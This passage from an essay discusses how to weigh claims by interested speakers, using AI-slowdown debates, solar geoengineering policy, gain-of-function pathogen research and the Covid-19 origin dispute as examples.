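A claim that serves the speaker's interests can still be true, or at least closer to the truth than competing claims. For example, the US Army and Navy's low estimates of Soviet missiles served their interests but were more accurate than higher estimates.

The sensible response to an interested speaker is to give the statement less weight and look elsewhere. Suppose AI companies would call for a slowdown 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the odds were even should then move only to 60 per cent on hearing the call. Other evidence could move that person much further, and most of it has nothing to do with what anyone wants:

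| Claim | Who gains if people believe it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States must race China | American AI companies and officials who oppose regulation | Signs that China is concentrating chips and researchers on self-improving AI and would continue if the United States slowed |
| The testing framework must stay secret | Officials who want to avoid scrutiny | A judge reads the papers in private and agrees that they would help attackers |
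| AI development must slow down | Leading companies, if rules hurt rivals more | Independent testers find the same dangerous behaviour in several companies' models |
| The calls to slow down are regulatory capture | Start-ups and their investors | Leading companies oppose exemptions for small ones, or lose interest once they fall behind |

Only the last claim is about motive, and proving it would not refute the third. Anthropic could be seeking an advantage over start-ups and also be right that AI is becoming dangerous.

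Forecasts with dates are especially useful. The deadline in Amodei's warning about the internet falls between March and September 2027. He said only that agents "could be capable" of such an attack, so he would not be proved wrong if none occurred, but testers could check whether agents have that capability. If they don't, and he postpones the date without lowering his estimate of the danger, that would resemble the Air Force's treatment of Soviet missiles.

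### Geoengineering and risky pathogen research

Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely with particles that aircraft release high in the atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a government stopped suddenly after decades of heavy use, much of the warming that the particles had masked would return within years. This is an extreme form of lock-in, and the people who began the programme would no longer be in charge.

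Policy on solar geoengineering is patchy. In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention made a non-binding agreement to avoid large-scale geoengineering projects. In 2024 Switzerland proposed a UN expert group to study solar geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal when countries could not agree. Tennessee and Florida have banned the practice, while a British government agency announced about £57 million for research in 2025, including small outdoor experiments. Opponents reasonably fear that research will create a lobby for using the technology and an excuse not to cut emissions, especially now that private companies hope to sell the service. But if governments refuse to study it, they will have to rely on whoever has a product ready in a future emergency.

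Research that makes germs more dangerous raises a problem closer to the AEC's, because the health agencies that reviewed such experiments also paid for them. In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Such work might help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but it might also start a pandemic. The US government paused funding for some of it in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with extra review. In May 2025 Trump ordered another pause and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy, a deadline they missed. A bill in the Senate would give decisions about such research to an independent board.

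The argument over the origin of Covid-19 shows how hard it is to judge such a dispute while it is going on. In March 2020 five scientists published an influential paper concluding that a laboratory origin was not plausible. Congressional investigators later released private messages in which some of the five took the possibility much more seriously. The scientists say they changed their minds as they examined the evidence, as good scientists should. Virologists had an interest in the answer because a laboratory accident would have threatened their funding. Politicians who wanted to blame China or American health officials had an interest in it too. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. China has still not released the early records that might settle the question.
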